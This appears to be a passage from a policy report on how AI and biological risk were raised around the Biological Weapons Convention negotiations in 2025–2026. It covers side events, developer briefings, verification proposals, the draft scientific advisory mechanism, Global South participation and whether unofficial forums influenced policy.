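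Even if the Working Group adopts its report in December 2026, the new bodies will not start work immediately, because a Review Conference due in 2027 must take the decisions. According to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025), delegations will probably reopen the text there. Meyer told the August session that it might have to find a way for the 2027 conference to put some measures into effect at once. Otherwise they could have to wait for the following conference, in 2032. By then, the AI models that delegates heard about in August 2026 will be many generations out of date.

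### Events on AI before August 2026

It is unclear whether anyone held a side event devoted to AI at the Working Group's meetings in 2023 or 2024. The closest known activity is the trial run of a scientific advisory body that the InterAcademy Partnership hosted in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. The partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records that participants came from all five UN regional groups and examined the benefits of AI for international cooperation as well as its risks. The exercise was more ambitious than a side event because the experts had two days and had to produce an assessment, but it took place away from the delegations whose negotiations it was meant to inform.

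NTI held a side event on AI in Geneva on 13 August 2025, a few weeks after publishing the AIxBio Global Forum's statement on biosecurity risks. NTI announced that the event would cover what States Parties, private industry and civil society could do about the risks, and would highlight the Forum. The event gave NTI a chance to present the Forum to governments that had no part in founding it, but the announcement does not show how they responded.

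Two events followed in December. The UN's *AI and the BWC*, a timetable, puts an event of that name in Room IX of the Palais des Nations from 09:00 to 09:45 on 11 December, without an organiser or speakers. Four days later the United States held an event on using AI to enforce the treaty. Its listed keynote speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State responsible for arms control. The United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), a flyer for the event, posed three questions:

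- "What exactly is AI?"
- How can it help to combat the threat of biological weapons?
- What does this mean for efforts to strengthen the treaty?

The most basic of these suggests that the organisers did not expect the audience to have much technical knowledge. UNODA's listing for the event named no speakers, but CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) confirms that DiNanno attended. Guthrie saw his presence as a sign of the political attention the proposal was receiving, since it came from the American president. He added that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved.

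On the same day, the annual meeting of States Parties opened and closed without discussing anything of substance. Russia had objected, as in the two previous years, to how observers could take part, and without agreement on that, the meeting could not adopt its rules of procedure. The chair, Ambassador Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for consultations, which were planned for 20 minutes but lasted 90. She then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none openly supported Russia.

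Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead of delivering them aloud. The American event went ahead because it did not need consent from Russia or anyone else. Delegates in Geneva that Monday could discuss AI and verification at the lunchtime event but not in the meeting they had come to attend, and they could not make any decisions that day based on what they heard.

### A simulation for diplomats

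The August 2026 programme opened with *Outbreak Unknown*, a simulation run by UNODA and AI Safety Asia, the Hong Kong organisation that also endorsed INHR's recommendations. The simulation's four listed facilitators included Clarissa Rios Rojas, who manages side events for the Support Unit. It was part of Science for Diplomats, a series funded by the European Union. Places were limited, and participants needed no technical training.

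UNODA describes the exercise in general terms. Participants work in teams to respond to a fast-moving international health emergency that involves AI. They have to act before they know what is happening, choose between competing priorities and coordinate with other countries. They also learn how AI and biotechnology are converging. Facilitators then lead a discussion relating the teams' experience to the subjects under negotiation in the Working Group.

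UNODA does not describe the scenario, and nobody appears to have published what the teams decided. The format resembles NTI's Munich exercise, but the players in Munich were mostly senior figures outside the BWC negotiations, whereas this simulation was for people who work on the treaty. NTI also published its players' views on six specific measures, while the Geneva simulation was meant to teach its participants.

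A simulation suits this audience because the treaty's weaknesses are easier to grasp under pressure. A team that suspects a deliberate attack will soon ask who can investigate, and learn that the BWC has no inspectors. It may also ask whether an AI company would report a suspicious user, which the treaty does not require. It is not known whether the facilitators raised either question. The exercise was due to end 15 minutes before the afternoon session, in which Meyer sent delegations into the crowded small-group meeting.

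### AI developers on the programme

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, was due to hold a briefing called "Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk" on Thursday 20 August. The listed speakers were Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic, Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Taylor works on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, according to the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt*, the programme for another event.

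The Simon Institute promised a current account of the AI capabilities and limits relevant to biological risk, how fast they are changing, and what the evidence supports. It planned to follow this with a moderated discussion of gaps in governance and how governments and the BWC might respond.

This group of speakers was unusual, since no frontier developer took part in NTI's 2025 Munich exercise or endorsed INHR's recommendations, and Google DeepMind was the only one in the OPCW's working group on AI. In Geneva, delegates could expect to question two leading American developers and a major Chinese laboratory together. They could ask Anthropic, for example, why it had judged in June that Mythos 5 did not cross its higher threshold for biological weapons, and then ask the Chinese laboratory whether it would have concluded the same.

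It may have been the first time American and Chinese AI developers were due to brief BWC delegations together. This is uncertain because the full speaker list for NTI's August 2025 event is unknown, as are the speakers at the December 2025 event "AI and the BWC".

No account of the briefing appears to be public, so it is unclear whether all four speakers came, how many delegates attended and what they asked. If the four speakers shared the 45 minutes equally, each had about 11 minutes with no questions, or seven to eight with 15 minutes of discussion. That is enough time to explain a conclusion, but hardly enough to explain how a company tested a model, which safeguards were on and what kind of attacker the company assumed.

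In its description, the Simon Institute also took as given that frontier AI is "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misusing biology. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people usually learn by doing, such as noticing when a cell culture looks wrong. The evidence that AI helps with planning is fairly strong, but the evidence that it helps with practical skill is weaker, as the randomised trial of novices showed. The organisers promised to cover what the evidence "does not yet support", so the speakers may have drawn this distinction.

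The developers would also have been describing their own products, and a company may benefit from appearing powerful or careful. Inglesby was the only listed speaker who did not work for a developer. An evaluator from a government AI safety institute, who would have had no product to sell, would have been a useful addition.

### AI as a tool for enforcing the treaty

The day before the developers' briefing, the United States and Germany were due to present AI as a way to help the BWC. They wrote in their description that the biotechnology industry had grown and working with biological agents had become easier. The panel would discuss practical near-term uses of AI and others that would need better models and more data. John Zadrozny was to moderate, with Rozanne Larsen, Willy Chertman, Amber Murch and Gunnar Jeremias as speakers, and Benjamin Himmler was to close the event. The official listing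 does not include their employers or the tools they would present.

The UNIDIR event on 21 August, where Jeremias was listed as a speaker from the University of Hamburg, is better documented. UNIDIR (2026) describes VERIBIO, an early-stage project at that university and the Technical University of Hamburg. Its researchers want to monitor industrial production that uses microbes without exposing the manufacturer's secrets. An AI model compares the "fingerprint" of the bacterial strain in use with the expected one. A deviation could mean that somebody has replaced a harmless strain with one that produces a harmful agent.

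This is one of the more concrete proposals for AI in verification, but a working system would need more than monitoring. Microbes mutate, equipment fails and companies change their processes for legitimate reasons, so some alerts will be false. In a hypothetical year with 2,000 monitored production runs, one of them illicit, a system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the lawful runs would produce about 20 false alarms. Inspectors could visit the sites to check the alerts, but the BWC has no inspectors. The monitoring would also cover only factories that agreed to install it, and a government with a secret programme would presumably run it elsewhere.

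Other speakers at UNIDIR's event presented tools that would come earlier in the process:

- VERTIC, an organisation that works on treaty verification, and King's College London mapped the routes by which a state might obtain an agent and turn it into a weapon. They listed the signs that each step would leave and checked which of them existing measures would catch. The annual reports that states already exchange left important gaps.
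- RAND presented its index of AI-enabled biological tools, which grades them by risk so that governments can single out the dangerous ones without restricting the rest.
- IBBIS presented a map of DNA suppliers and the Common Mechanism, its software for screening their orders.

Anyone who wants to use AI for verification has to decide what the software should look for, and the VERTIC and King's College work addresses that question, although it is not about AI. A model can search trade records or satellite images faster than a person, but only after someone has decided which patterns would suggest a weapons programme. That list of patterns could be an information hazard, because a violator could use it to learn what to conceal.

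### Misuse and verification lead to different negotiations

The developers' briefing and the American events both concerned AI, but they lead to different decisions. Delegates persuaded that AI could help an attacker would want regular scientific advice on that risk and perhaps rules for companies, which would have to come through national law because the treaty binds states. Those persuaded that AI could detect violations would want governments to share data and accept monitoring, which are among the most sensitive subjects in the BWC.

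The Working Group's draft report deals with verification and the dangers of AI in separate parts. The proposed science and technology mechanism would advise on the dangers of AI, and a new working group open to all States Parties would handle verification. Delegations argued over what the new group should discuss, but had agreed on most of the topics by the end of the August session. The OPCW, in contrast, asked a single group of experts to consider both how AI could help inspectors and how it could help someone evade them.

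Promoting AI for verification is easier for a government than accepting a binding system. On the opening day the United States, which had organised or co-organised two events on the subject, raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. CBW Events does not record why. The United States may prefer practical tools that states can adopt voluntarily, which would be consistent with its rejection of the verification protocol in 2001, but this is an inference.

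India wanted any verification arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all States Parties. CBW Events does not report that India mentioned AI in this context, but the principle would be hard to meet if a few countries built the software and the others had to trust its results. A government accused on the basis of another country's model would want to know how the model worked and what data its builders had used. The organisers of the American events may have had answers to this objection, but none are public.

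### The proposed science and technology mechanism

The Working Group has made much progress towards agreeing on a standing source of scientific advice. The draft combines a Review Group open to all States Parties with a smaller Reporting Committee for concentrated technical work. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. A group on AI would be an obvious early choice, as it was at the OPCW, but delegations have not decided to create one.

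The Review Group would report to States Parties every year and give each Review Conference a compilation covering five years. Some delegations had wanted timely annual reports, while others wanted only the Review Conference, held every five years, to consider them. A small group led by Pakistan found the compromise in August, and delegations marked the relevant paragraphs green. Annual reporting matters particularly for AI, because a committee that reported only every five years would not have covered ChatGPT until 2027.

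The same small group decided which topics the Review Group would discuss, how to create the temporary groups and how to fill vacancies on the committee. The agreement on temporary groups came on 20 August, a few hours after the developers were due to speak. There is no evidence that the briefing influenced it, and delegations had been working on the mechanism for years.

Scientists would serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and would declare conflicts of interest. Delegations asked what should happen if somebody failed to declare one, and whether the state that nominated the person would share the blame. They did not settle either question in that discussion. Both would matter if a state nominated an employee of an AI company, who could explain test results that outsiders cannot interpret but might also be advising on risks from the employer's own model. Excluding developers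 would avoid this conflict but leave the committee dependent on what companies choose to publish.

UNIDIR and the Support Unit held a lunchtime event on the design of the mechanism on 20 August, with a speaker listed from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. According to UNIDIR, speakers recommended that a committee record dissenting views in its report. This would suit AI, where experts looking at the same evidence often disagree about how much a model helps an attacker. The speakers also agreed that the mechanism should only advise, and stressed that scientists need to write briefly and plainly if they want diplomats to use their work. UNIDIR's summary is more informative than anything published about the developers' briefing, though it comes from an organiser and omits the number of delegates who attended.

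A dispute over who may donate to an assistance fund could still delay official scientific advice on AI, even if no delegation objects to the advice. Many delegations treat the scientific advice mechanism as part of a package with a second mechanism, on international cooperation and assistance, and have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts match. The assistance mechanism needs money, but the United States objected to wording that would allow contributions from sources other than States Parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU could not pay.

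### The dispute over the Tianjin Guidelines

Delegations also disagreed over the sentence on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. China would accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge", which, unlike "endorse", recognises the guidelines without clearly approving of them. Iran proposed "take note" instead, a phrase diplomats often use for documents on which they prefer to express no opinion. Russia indirectly indicated that it opposed the American proposal to delete the sentence.

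CBW Events does not record why the United States wanted the deletion or whether delegations later resolved the matter. The US State Department had supported the drafting project in 2021, so the American attitude had evidently changed. The guidelines' Chinese name and origin may have made them less welcome, or the United States may have objected more generally to including outside documents in the report, but both explanations are guesses.

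The dispute has little practical effect, because scientists can follow the guidelines whatever the Working Group writes. But a reference in a BWC document would strengthen the case for using them as a model for AI companies' codes of conduct, as INHR recommends. The dispute also shows that joint authorship does little to protect a text once the governments behind it fall out.

The experts were still working together on 18 August, the day after the American proposal, when UNODA listed Inglesby, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Ljupčo Gjorgjinski on the same panel. Inglesby's and Zhang's centres had helped to produce the guidelines, and Gjorgjinski had suggested their name. The panel's subject was mirror biology, the possibility of building organisms from mirror images of natural molecules. Panama and Peru organised the event with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and suggested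 that the future science mechanism could follow the subject. AI developers could likewise find a few interested governments to hold an event with them and then raise the matter in the negotiations.

### The deadline of December 2026

The Working Group's last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of States Parties from 14 to 16 December. It is unclear whether either will have side events on AI. The official page for the Working Group's December session, UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, listed none in late June, before registration had opened. Outside experts have kept raising the subject. On 25 November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover risks from AI along with threats to agriculture and equipment.

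Five days is a short time for the subjects Meyer set aside, although diplomats often make their final concessions only near a deadline. The annual meeting then has to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. It can do so even if Russia objects to observers again, because earlier annual meetings made such procedural decisions.

Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Guthrie doubts that many states would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have already wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. It could provide a basis for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks, and would not require states to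 settle the dispute over assistance first. However, the AI developers had come to discuss how to prevent anyone from making biological weapons, and advice tied to investigations would mostly concern weapons already used.

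## How far China and the Global South took part

The Chinese participants in the unofficial forums came mostly from a few research centres and non-profits. About a third of the people NTI names as members of its Forum came from the Global South, meaning low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. But no institution in those countries had a listed speaker at the August 2026 side events on AI, where organisers could reach treaty negotiators directly.

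### Counting the names

Four published lists allow a rough count. NTI lists the Forum members who wanted their participation known and the signatories of the July 2025 statement. INHR lists the organisations that endorsed its recommendations, and UNODA lists the speakers for the four side events.

Each person counts under the country where their institution is based, so a Nigerian scientist at a British university would count for Britain. Singapore and South Korea are high-income countries, so they fall outside the Global South. Serving officials are people listed under a ministry, a government agency or an intergovernmental body such as WHO. Staff of universities, academies and research institutes do not count as officials, even if a government pays them.

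| Published list | Names | China | Global South | Frontier developers | Serving officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named members of the Forum | 19 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | 43 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Organisations endorsing the INHR recommendations (UN copy) | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed speakers at four BWC side events on AI, August 2026 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total entries | 95 | 11 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

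Some people and institutions appear on more than one list. Tianjin University and Concordia AI are each on three, so they account for six of the 11 Chinese entries. Of the 14 entries from the Global South, India and Nigeria have five each, and the rest come from Argentina, Jordan and a centre based in both Guinea and Switzerland.

A few organizations are hard to classify. NTI gives no country for the Tech Governance Project, which is on the first two lists, or for 4NBIO, which is on the second. If both are in the Global South, the Global South's total rises to 17. Two of the speakers in Geneva came from AI Safety Asia, which INHR places in Hong Kong. Including Hong Kong would raise China's total to 13. One of the two speakers, Jo Yi Chow, also represented SEA Bio, a network of 24 biosecurity researchers from seven Southeast Asian countries. The three developers at the side events include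 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also trains large models.

The number of officials is a minimum, because five speakers at the American and German event had no employer listed and some of them probably worked for the two governments. Among the officials who can be identified, only Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo of Nigeria's biotechnology agency works for a government in the Global South, and none works for the Chinese government.

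The Global South accounts for six of the 19 named Forum members but only six of the 43 signatories. Most signatories who were not named members work in North America or Europe. These signatories, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church, probably brought the statement more publicity, but they also made the list less representative.

### What the unpublished lists hide

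According to NTI, the Forum has "more than 25" members, so at least seven are unnamed. If it has exactly 26, between six and 13 could be from the Global South, and between two and nine from China. NTI described the 50 or more experts in the 2024 working groups only by type of organisation. INHR lists the 13 countries represented in its wider dialogue, and India is the only one in the Global South. INHR does not name the members of its working group on biology.

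The names missing from public participant lists are probably not a random sample. People whose employer or government might object have the most reason to stay off these lists, so the lists may undercount Chinese companies and officials in particular. Readers cannot check this, nor can they verify claims of "international" participation when organisers give no names or numbers.

Although the membership is secret, the group that compares evaluations draws its testers from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, according to NTI (2026), so the Global South is absent by design. The group has good reason to recruit testers, but its reporting template may later influence which models companies release in countries that had no part in writing it.

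### Attending, speaking, drafting and setting the agenda

A participant list does not show how much influence each person had. Attendees hear the discussion and may change it, speakers also decide what the audience hears during their talks, and drafters choose the words that others will quote. The people who set the agenda or fund the meeting have the most control, because they decide which question it addresses and whom to invite.

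Most of the public evidence about the Forum's members in the Global South shows only that they attended. Lobna Ben Khelifa of Applied Science University in Jordan appears only on the membership list. Maria Espona of ArgIQ in Argentina and Ayodotun Bobadoye and Oyewale Tomori, who work at Nigerian institutions, are on the list and also signed the statement. Signing shows more involvement than attending, but it does not show that they helped write the text. Members may well have commented on drafts, since the full Forum discusses its working groups' output, but NTI does not say who contributed what.

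The Indian members have taken part in more ways. Suryesh Namdeo of the Indian Institute of Science signed the statement. Ravi Panwar, a retired general at the United Services Institution of India, was a featured speaker at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026. His institution also endorsed INHR's recommendations, and INHR says it consulted the endorsers, so the institution had some chance to influence the text.

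The Shanghai AI Laboratory had one of the four speaking places at the developers' briefing. Tianjin University helped draft the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, and it also helped set the agenda, because China presented the guidelines to other states.

Concordia AI, which convenes the evaluation group with NTI, has one of the deepest documented roles in the newer work. It can influence which questions the group studies and whom it invites. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have a comparable role in the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, which they helped to found. As a safety organisation with bases in China and Singapore, Concordia AI can bring Chinese testers into the discussion, but it cannot commit a Chinese developer or ministry to anything.

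No known donor to these unofficial forums is based in China or the Global South. The money came from American charities, from Founders Pledge and, for the simulation in Geneva, from the European Union. Some governments instead gained control over an agenda by hosting an event, as China and Morocco did with the OPCW. India held its own conference in New Delhi on 1 December 2025 for the BWC's fiftieth anniversary. The announcement by India's Ministry of External Affairs, *50 Years of BWC*, listed AI, synthetic biology and partnerships in the Global South on the programme. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar said at the opening that the Global South must take ownership of efforts to modernise the treaty (RNA Media, 2025).

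### Who is missing

No Chinese company that releases leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu AI, appears on any of the four lists. This is a serious gap, because a company makes the most important decisions about such models before release. Zhipu's chief executive signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in 2024, so Chinese developers can evidently endorse a text on weapons of mass destruction when the setting suits them. Some of these developers may also belong to the evaluation group.

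Chinese officials are absent from the lists, so the Chinese experts have to report what they learn to their government, and outsiders can rarely see whether they do. The absence does not mean that Beijing ignores the subject, because Chinese officials negotiate at the BWC and the OPCW.

AI developers from Africa and Latin America are also missing, although expertise exists there. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria was one of three people who briefed a meeting on AI and the BWC, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024). He and another professor gave the more technical presentations, on what AI could mean for biosecurity and international cooperation. The academies had invited him as an expert on AI, whereas most of the Global South's representatives in NTI's Forum come from biology or security.

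### Possible reasons

Organisers seldom explain why people were absent. None appears to have published a list of people who declined an invitation, or to have said that visa problems kept someone away. Visas and air fares may plausibly have kept people from meetings in Geneva, Munich or Cambridge, but they cannot explain absences from the Forum's online meetings.

There is better evidence that many governments lack staff and money. *BWC at 50* (Sharma, 2025), an article for an Indian defence think tank, found that most of the states that had not filed the BWC's annual reports were in the Global South. Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, asked for resources to build institutions and scientific support. A ministry that struggles to file an annual report is unlikely to send someone to a voluntary discussion of AI.

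Organisers may also have found no official responsible for the subject in many countries. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* reports that only 27 per cent of 141 countries assessed, or about 38, had a national AI strategy, and that none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. The article seems to date from before the Paris summit of February 2025, so more countries probably have a strategy now.

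Funders' priorities may have influenced who attended, though the evidence is indirect. INHR's biology group grew out of the dialogue on military AI that Founders Pledge funded, so it started with contacts in defence and in the major powers. There is no sign that a donor asked anyone to leave out Africa or Latin America.

Political risk and export controls affect Chinese participants most. Chinese and American laws on sharing technical information help explain why the talks stay general, but they are a weaker explanation for why a company sends nobody to a public briefing. A Chinese firm might also fear that anything it said about its models' dangers would be used to justify further American restrictions, but no company has given this as its reason for staying away.

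The rest of the August 2026 programme suggests that organisers' choices also matter. For the side event on mirror biology, UNODA listed diplomats from Panama and Peru and Peter Ahabwe Babigumira, a Ugandan public health specialist. Babigumira was also due to speak on the biotechnology industry and on assistance to countries that suffer an attack. So the cost of travelling to Geneva had not kept Global South speakers out of the session, although the diplomats may already have been based there. The AI events had no Global South speakers. Babigumira's listing for three panels also suggests that organisers were drawing on a small pool.

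### Access and distrust

Unlike NTI, many governments in the Global South come to the BWC concerned first with access to technology. Article X requires members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology, and developing countries have long complained that richer members neglect it. In August 2025 Uganda, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, argued that the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed how weakly states apply the article. Iran and Mozambique also asked for better access to technology, and Laos called such access a "legal right", according to Sharma.

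Sharma infers from this emphasis that the countries struggle to obtain biotechnology. That is probably true of many, but access is also a bargaining demand, and a government may press hardest for it when others want something in return. The countries' priorities also differ. India, for example, has put as much weight on national rules, monitoring biological threats and training researchers as on access.

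Their distrust of new controls predates AI. During the failed negotiations on a verification protocol, some states regarded the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of supplier countries, as discriminatory. They may see a managed-access scheme run by American or European institutions the same way. Sharma thinks that because the same equipment can serve medicine or weapons, states cannot carry out Article X properly without legally binding checks on compliance.

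A speaker at a session of the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026 said that any system of governance that "conflates open source with danger makes a huge mistake", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026). Laboratories with little money depend on free tools. The speaker still wanted developers to assess dangerous models before release and check the identity of people who use them, which is close to NTI's framework for managed access.

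A biosecurity specialist on the panel objected to central control, arguing that India's scientific institutions vary too much for a single authority in Delhi to oversee them all. The specialist wanted to strengthen the biosafety and information security offices that some laboratories already have. According to Digital Watch's summary, models trained mainly on Western data also fail 20 to 30 per cent of the biological safety benchmarks relevant to Southeast Asia, though it does not name the study behind the figure. If the figure is right, evaluators in four rich or powerful jurisdictions could miss failures that matter elsewhere.

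An unnamed participant at the Forum's first meeting said that "the risks will come for free", which is also an argument for inclusion. A pandemic would reach countries that have no AI industry, many of which have weak health systems. This is a good reason to give them a say in how much risk is acceptable, but it does not by itself show that they should help design a technical test, for which knowledge matters more than exposure to the danger.

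### The case for smaller groups

One argument for small forums is that an agreement between the United States and China would achieve more than a statement from a hundred countries that train no large models. A few companies and governments control the most capable models and could change them without waiting for anyone else. A small group can also meet quickly, protect dangerous information and discuss technical detail. The older institutions are weak alternatives, and the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, describes both the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization as ill-equipped for modern biological threats.

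This argument works well for general-purpose models, which are expensive to train, but less well for biological AI models. NTI's article on the Global South points out that the computing power used to train a biological model is a poor guide to its risk. A small model from a university in Brazil or Kenya could therefore be dangerous too. Screening of DNA orders has the same weakness, because an attacker can look for a supplier in a country that does not require it.

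A small group is therefore much easier to justify for comparing tests than for deciding who may use a tool. Judging whether a scientist in Lagos is trustworthy requires people who can recognize a reputable laboratory there. Without them, a vetting system will turn away honest researchers or rely on signs that a fraudster can copy.

At the summit in India, Butchello, who works on biosecurity at NTI, argued for national rules that focus on the most dangerous capabilities and leave most low-risk uses lightly supervised. This would partly address fears about new controls by limiting the burden on ordinary science, but someone would still have to decide which capabilities are the most dangerous.

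### Fellowships and regional events

Organisers have responded to criticism about inclusion mainly with training, fellowships and regional meetings. UNODA's Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship trains young professionals for three months, and its fellows presented posters outside the Assembly Hall during the BWC session in August 2026. The 2026 fellows include a Nigerian official of the African Union Commission, a Malaysian specialist in biotechnology policy and a researcher at the Indian Institute of Science who works on AIxBio governance (UNODA, 2026). Presenting a poster gives a fellow little influence over that session, but the fellowship could matter more in ten years if some fellows return as delegates.

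Training could also take place closer to home. Panellists recommended using regional hubs to deliver short courses on protecting genetic data and automated laboratories (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR also let people attend at least one of its August 2026 side events online, which costs less than a fellowship and requires no visa.

Regional meetings can change what people discuss. In March 2026 CEPI and WHO's Regional Office for Africa held a two-day workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness, including a platform CEPI is building. CEPI reports that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances and to be made by representative bodies. The platform was still under development, so CEPI could act on these demands before the rules were fixed.

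Events held in the Global South are not always led by people from the region. The programme for the Atlantic Council and INHR's New Delhi panel, *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia*, lists six featured speakers. Panwar is the only one listed from an institution in the Global South. Another is from AI Safety Asia, which also supplied the moderator, and the other four are from American organisations or INHR's Geneva office.

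At the BWC meeting in December 2025, the NTS Centre, a research centre in Singapore, organised a side event on biosecurity in the Asia-Pacific. It presented two of its own reports on Southeast Asia and invited specialists from Britain and Japan to comment. The event was not about AI, and Singapore can afford such events more easily than its neighbours can, but the centre chose the subject itself and based the discussion on its own research.

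## What changed because of these meetings

The evidence available by early December 2026 does not show that any unofficial meeting held since 2023 changed the text of a weapons treaty, a law, or how a frontier developer releases its models. The smaller results are that an institution created by NTI has guarded a sensitive dataset for Microsoft, and that BWC delegations have argued over a sentence about guidelines drafted by academics.

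### Four questions about influence

Governments, companies and forums discuss the same risks, so similar wording in a meeting report and a later law proves little. A claim of influence is more convincing if it survives four questions:

- Did the forum make the proposal before the government or company acted?
- Did an identifiable person or document carry it to the people who took the decision?
- Does the official or company text cite the forum, or copy something distinctive from it?
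- Would the change probably have happened anyway?

If the answer to the first question is no, the forum did not influence the original decision, though it may still have affected how others carried it out. The last question always requires judgement. If a law was already in preparation, or several other groups wanted the same thing, the forum's contribution is harder to isolate.

This method is better at exposing false claims of credit than at finding all real influence. It cannot detect a confidential briefing, a bad idea that participants talked an official out of, or a lesson that someone applies years later in a government post.

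Biological attacks were rare before the forums existed, so three more years without a major one, or without any that used AI, are not evidence that the forums worked. Guthrie points out in CBW Events that biological weapons have not spread in the past half-century as many commentators feared they would.

### A proposal that came three years late

The BWC's States Parties decided in December 2022 to develop a scientific advisory body, according to the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). INHR's dialogue set up its working group on AI and biology in May 2024, and INHR's recommendations of December 2025 included a call for governments to consider a way to give BWC members scientific advice on AI. Because the States Parties' decision came first, the creation of an advisory body at the 2027 Review Conference would not by itself show that INHR's recommendation had succeeded.

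Delegations also had a detailed design for the advisory body before INHR published. The BWC Working Group's draft report of 1 October 2025 described a committee of up to 25 experts, a schedule of meetings and rules on conflicts of interest. The idea predates that draft. InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) cites a working paper on a scientific advisory process from the treaty's 2020 meetings and a UNIDIR study from June 2021.

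INHR's proposal therefore fails the first question, and INHR cannot take credit for creating the advisory body. INHR could still help put AI on the body's agenda. Under the October 2025 draft, the committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside experts. If a delegation asked for a working group on AI and cited INHR, that would be good evidence of this narrower influence.

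At UNIDIR's event in August 2026, speakers advised that a scientific committee should record dissenting views. The October 2025 draft already required the committee's reports to include "different and any minority views", so the speakers may have strengthened support for an existing rule.

The trial run in Trieste in February 2024 is more likely to have had an influence. It also came after the 2022 decision, but delegations were still working out the design. The scientists showed that a mixed group from all regions could assess AI in two days, which could have reassured delegations that doubted this was possible. A working paper that used the trial to argue for a particular design would help to show that it influenced the delegations.

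### Treaty texts

The draft report of October 2025 does not mention AI. NTI had held its side event on the Forum's statement in Geneva on 13 August, seven weeks before the draft's date, so some delegates had probably heard the Forum's case.

The draft encourages states to remain vigilant about "emerging and converging technologies" and to prevent their misuse through national measures. This wording covers AI without naming it. Diplomats have reasons to prefer a general term, which will not become outdated before the next Review Conference and gives delegations one less definition to dispute. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that delegates were uninterested in AI.

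The draft also encourages states to use horizon scanning, but this probably doesn't reflect NTI's work. Scientific advisers had long used the technique, and NTI published its first AIxBio horizon scan in March 2026, five months after the draft.

One passage suggests that the case for involving AI developers had made little progress. Under the draft, the expert committee should draw its members from "research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations". The list does not include AI companies. A temporary working group could invite experts from industry, so developers could still take part, but only if invited.

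Delegations have since revised the draft repeatedly. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists a 33-page revision dated 27 August 2026. The October text shows what delegations were considering then, but not whether AI will appear in the final report.

Ambassador Meyer's opening remarks in August 2026 show how hard it is to trace an idea in a speech to its source. He warned about viruses designed with AI, and NTI's March horizon scan had described an experiment that used AI to design viruses. But Meyer referred only to "recent reports", and he could have read about the experiment in a newspaper or a scientific journal, so his remarks don't show whether the scan influenced him.

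The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines have a much clearer link to treaty text, because the draft names them. In October 2025 the proposed wording was that States Parties "welcome" the guidelines as a useful model for voluntary use. By August 2026 "welcome" had weakened to "acknowledge". The reference would not exist without the academics' work on the guidelines, but that project began before 2023 and was not about AI.

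The change of verb also shows the limits of expert agreement. The Tribune's *Science evolves at the speed of light, diplomats move slowly* quotes Meyer as saying that the "biggest gap" in governing biological weapons is the "international situation", by which he meant national positions tied to the polarisation of foreign policy. If he is right, better technical briefings will help most with questions in which governments have no strong political interest. In August, for example, a small group settled how often the scientific body should report, while the dispute over the guidelines continued.

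On chemical weapons, the OPCW's working group gave AI its own official report, but the text of the CWC has not changed.

### Laws and national plans

According to Carter, one government document from the very beginning of this period, the British discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, cited NTI's 2023 report on AI and biology. Officials had evidently read the report, but the government had already announced in September 2023 that the summit would consider threats to biosecurity, so NTI supplied evidence for an existing concern. The discussion paper imposed no duties on anyone.

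The Paris session of February 2025 gave biosecurity specialists access to people who write and apply EU law. It did not cause the EU's AI Act to mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the preamble already mentioned them when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The session could have affected how the European Commission's AI Office interprets the Act, but no public record shows that it did.

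Screening of DNA orders has an even longer history. An industry group adopted a common screening protocol in 2009, and the US government issued guidance the following year. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told officials to write a new framework, which they published in April 2024. NTI had worked on DNA screening for years, and its staff may have influenced American policy through that work. The Forum first met in the month the framework was published, too late to have influenced it, and INHR and the London scientists published their screening recommendations after that.

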